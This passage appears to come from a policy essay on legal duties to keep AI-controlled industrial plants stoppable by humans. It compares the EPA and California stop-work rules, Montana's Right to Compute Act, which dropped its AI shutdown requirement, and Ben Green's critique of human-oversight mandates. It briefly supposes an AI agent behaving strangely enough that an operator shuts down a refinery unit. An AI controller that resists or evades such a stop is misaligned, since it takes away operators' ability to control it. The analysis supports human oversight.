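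The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) adopted similar wording in its *Safer Communities by Chemical Accident Prevention* rule of March 2024. The rule covers many chemical plants and other sites with dangerous processes, as well as refineries, but its stop-work provisions apply only when the hazard is a potential catastrophic release. Companies have until May 2027 to comply with those provisions. They may never have to, because in March 2025, under a new administration, the EPA announced that it would reconsider the rule. California's refinery rules are state law and do not depend on the federal ones.

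Neither rule mentions AI, but both still apply when an AI agent is the reason for a shutdown. An operator in charge of a Californian refinery unit may shut it down because an agent is behaving strangely, just as they may for a leaking pipe. But the rules cover only the person's authority, not whether the agent has an off switch or what the valves do afterwards. By contrast, Article 14 requires a working stop and largely lets the deployer decide who may use it, as long as that person has the necessary authority.

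Having the legal authority to stop a process also does not ensure that people will use it. The Milford Haven operators could have shut their unit down but did not. A stop-work rule would help most when operators doubt their authority, as those at Yokkaichi did, and least when they have not noticed a problem.

### Montana's vanishing shutdown duty

In April 2025 Montana enacted Senate Bill 212, the Right to Compute Act. Most of it limits the state's power to restrict people's use of computers, but one section covers critical infrastructure controlled by AI.

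As first proposed, the bill would have required the company using the AI to be able to disable the AI's control of the facility and return it to human control within a reasonable time. The company would also have had to consider what a shutdown might disrupt and have a fallback for running the facility without the AI. The text was better than Article 14 in two respects: it mentioned time, however loosely, and it dealt with what happens to the facility once the AI is off.

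The enacted version no longer requires the company to be able to switch the AI off. After deploying the system, the company must develop a reasonable risk management policy that takes account of a recognised framework, such as the one from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. A plan prepared under federal requirements also meets this duty. A good policy would surely include a way to disconnect the AI, but a company could leave it out and argue that it had considered the framework. Because the policy comes after deployment, the AI may be running the facility before anyone has written down how to stop it.

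Unlike a stop button, a general policy can cover risks that nobody can stop by hand. If a fault unfolds in two seconds, for example, a company should be working on automatic limits. This is a reason to require both a policy and a stop button, but Montana's legislators kept only the policy requirement.

### Can a duty to oversee make things worse?

Ben Green (2022), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, examined 41 policies and argued that they have two flaws. First, people are mostly unable to do the oversight the policies require. Second, by relying on this oversight, the policies make it look acceptable to use algorithms that are faulty or should not be making the decision at all. When something goes wrong, the human overseer takes the blame, which shields the agency and the developer.

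Green would require an agency to justify using an algorithm for a given decision and to show evidence that the proposed oversight works. The public would then get to review the case, and the agency could go ahead only with approval.

Green was writing about government algorithms that help decide matters such as bail and welfare benefits, but the objection applies quite well to plants. Uber used a safety driver to make an experimental car acceptable on public roads, though nobody had shown that one person could watch an uneventful road for hours. A company could use Article 14 in the same way, by pointing to its stop button, its trained operator and its paragraph on automation bias. None of these would show whether the operator catches one bad valve move in ten or nine in ten.

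Plants can also supply the evidence more easily than most government agencies, because an engineer can put a known fault into a simulator and time the crew's response, while the right bail decision is hard to establish. Green's demand is therefore less burdensome for plants than it may sound, and the NRC has made a version of it for years.

The best reply to Green is that tests cover only the faults someone thought of. The first Lion Air crew to face MCAS had never heard of it, but they could stop it because the 737 had cutout switches for stabiliser faults in general. A law that allowed a stop only where a company had already proved its value might leave people without one when a fault arose that nobody had tested for.

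This is a strong argument for requiring the switch, but it does not justify relying on the person who has to use it, since the next crew had the same switches and crashed. Process engineers already make this distinction. A plant can give its operators every means of stopping a process, but it has to justify any risk reduction it claims from them. The Commission's guidelines on Article 14 could adopt the same rule. Every high-risk controller would need a stop, and a provider that relies on the stop to call its system safe would have to produce test results.
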